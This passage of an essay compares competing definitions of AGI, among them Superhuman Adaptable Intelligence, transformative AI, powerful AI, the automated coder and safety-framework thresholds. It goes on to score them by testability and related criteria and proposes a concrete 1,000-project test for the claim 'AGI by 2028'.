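In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, object to the word "general". They argue that people are good at the skills their ancestors needed to survive and bad at most others, but feel general because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people, since he loses to programs that are not especially hard to write.

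Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that these are always limited, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

That is true, but most definitions of AGI don't require complete generality. A general practitioner doesn't perform heart surgery, but patients still understand what "general" means. Pennachin and Goertzel used the word in this relative sense from the start.

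The group also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every problem. However, the theorem averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. Human tasks have a lot in common, so learning one can help with another. The group accepts that this sometimes happens but stresses that tasks can also compete for a model's capacity.

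They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a replacement. A system has SAI if it can learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure SAI by how quickly the system learns. They say a good definition must be achievable, consistent and measurable, and they reject seven quotations from earlier definitions for failing one of these tests. The wording of OpenAI's Charter appears twice, once attributed to the wrong authors, and they reject it for a different reason each time.

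SAI also has trouble with the last test. The group admits it has not defined "useful". Measuring how fast a system learns avoids an endless checklist of skills, but somebody still has to choose which tasks it should learn, since a system might learn chess in an hour and never learn to manage staff.

Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. Tool use makes this choice less clear, because a general model can call a specialised program to fold proteins, just as Astra called the route finder it had written. The group also expects specialists to work together in larger systems, so it may disagree with people building general agents less about what to build than about the term AGI.

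### What the other terms measure

Four alternatives are already in use.

| Term | What it measures | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | The effect on society | How large the effect must be, and which system caused it |
| Powerful AI | Ability, speed and number of copies | What "smarter" means, and which fields are relevant |
| Automated coder | Whether a company would give up its engineers or its AI | How much the engineers still contribute |
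| Thresholds in safety frameworks | A particular dangerous ability | How much help or harm is enough |

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has used "transformative AI" since 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what a comparable change would look like. The timing is also unclear. If a system released in 2030 would have transformed the economy in 20 years, but a better one released in 2035 does so in three, either could count as the first transformative AI. Ben Mann also uses the term for his hiring test, which gives it a second meaning.

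Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says such a system must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and able to work alone for weeks. This definition settles the argument about tools, because it includes a mouse, a keyboard and internet access. But it also requires that the computers used for training be able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which depends on the developer's data centre as well as on the model.

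Narayanan and Kapoor object that Amodei's definition mixes capability with power. Proving a theorem is a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments depend partly on what people allow AI to do. The definition also needs to be more precise before anyone can check a forecast against it. In January 2026 Amodei said powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* translates an Anthropic prediction into more testable claims. One is that AI will be able to do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, though there might not be enough computing power for it to do them all at once.

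The automated coder looks the most precise of the four, but an AI can meet one of its two descriptions without meeting the other. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it as the full automation of coding, while the group's test is only whether the leading company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI. Suppose a company's engineers could finish 10 projects a year without AI, its AI could finish 20 without engineers, and together they finish 50. If forced to choose, the company would keep the AI, so the AI passes the test. But firing the engineers would cut output by 60%, so people are still doing essential work.

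AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, rather than for generality. The company commits to stronger safeguards once a model has the ability. A narrow program could cross such a threshold even though a broadly capable office assistant might not. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a rule that triggers protective action can reasonably accept false alarms, but a public verdict that AGI has arrived cannot. A company that strengthens its safeguards as a precaution has not shown that its model has the dangerous ability.

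### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones, a researcher in Mexico, proposes five criteria for deciding whether a definition can settle a public dispute:

- Testability: competent people could agree on whether a system had passed.
- Breadth: the definition fixes a wide range of tasks in advance, or requires success in unfamiliar conditions.
- Autonomy: it states whether a system must set its own goals or may wait for instructions.
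- Comparison: it specifies the people or other standard that the system has to match.
- Stability: results stay comparable over time, and nobody can change the rule after seeing them.

He applies them to five kinds of definition.

| Definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at many mental tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
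| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

None of the definitions scores high on every criterion, and the one that makes it easiest to declare AGI scores worst. He tests them on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim can hold if AGI only requires beating people at a chosen set of tasks. It fails under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which uses the same comparison but requires AI to match the adult on every ability, including memory.

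Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and he acknowledges that nobody has checked whether others would score them the same way. His high testability score for the ten-abilities definition seems generous, since that definition has no fixed questions. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. He relied on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and Astra's results on its successor would at least reopen the question.

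He adds an audit of who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify it and who may revise it. The audit matters most to countries that regulate AI using thresholds written elsewhere. The 19 countries in a Latin American index produce about 6.6% of world output but receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI. He doesn't think these countries need to write their own definitions, but they do need experts who can examine imported ones and refuse changes that don't suit them. He discloses that he would benefit professionally if governments adopted this idea.

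### Why keep the word?

People who want to know whether machines will ever be able to do whatever people can do need a name for the subject, and a way to discuss what companies say they are doing. METR's *AGI* notes that several AI companies have announced that they intend to build AGI, and critics can't hold them to that, or object to it, without using the word. The writer Jasmine Sun traces the term's history in *agi (disambiguation)* and, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, concludes that AGI is better understood as an aspiration than as a technical milestone.

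Aguilera Briones chose his criteria to settle disputes, and accepts that a term meant to bring people into one conversation can be much vaguer. He compares "intelligence" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. Competent speakers keep disagreeing about such words because the words express approval as well as describing something, but nobody proposes to drop "democracy" for that reason. Toner also accepts that love and justice are useful though fuzzy concepts, and says that vagueness is an advantage in slang such as "AGI-pilled".

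New terms don't stay clear for long either. A reader of Toner's essay doubts that "superintelligence" will help, because people are already stretching its meaning as they did with "AGI". The same is likely to happen to any term that companies can use to raise their share price.

This defence works for AGI as the name of a subject, but not for "AGI by 2028". That phrase sounds like a prediction of a particular event, yet two people can agree with it while expecting different events.

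### Rewriting "AGI by 2028"

Even the date is ambiguous, because "by 2028" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. METR's time horizon would grow eightfold during 2028 if it doubled every four months. The version below uses the end of 2028 and is one of many reasonable choices.

| What to fix | Choice |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 projects, 20 from each of 50 occupations, chosen at random from those done mainly on a computer; each takes a professional about 40 hours |
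| Comparison group | Professionals with at least five years' experience, who do the same projects |
| Reliability | Clients accept at least 90% of the agent's work, or as much as they accept of the professionals' work if that is lower; they also accept at least 15 of 20 projects in at least 45 occupations |
| Supervision | The client writes a brief and answers questions for up to an hour; nobody corrects the work or picks the best of several attempts |
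| Cost | No more than the professional's fee, including computing and the client's time |
| Tools | Internet access and any software the professional could use, with one harness for all 50 occupations |

The claim is then that by 31 December 2028, an AI agent on public sale will be able to pass this test. An independent body would collect the projects after the developer had fixed the model and the harness, so nobody could train the model on them. Clients would judge the work without knowing who had done it. The body would publish its result by mid-2029.

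The rule about individual occupations prevents an agent from making up for very poor legal work with excellent programming. It also allows for bad luck. An agent whose true success rate in an occupation is 90% has a 99% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 projects accepted, compared with 2% for an agent whose true rate is 50%.

Internet access creates a loophole, because an agent with a budget could hire a freelancer to do the project. The rules would have to forbid paying people to help but still allow the agent to buy software. The test would also be expensive. The professionals' time alone would cost $2 million, for 40,000 hours at $50 an hour. This is one reason forecasters usually settle for cheaper and narrower tests.

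Today's agents would very probably fail, since clients would reject about four-fifths of the best agents' work on the Remote Labor Index. But someone who expects agents to pass by the end of 2028 could bet against someone who doesn't, even if the two disagree about whether passing would make an agent AGI.

Patel, for example, could object that an agent might pass without learning anything from one project to the next. To test whether it learns, the organisers could have the agent do all 20 projects in an occupation for the same client, one after another, and pass it only if it needs fewer corrections by the end, as a new employee would.
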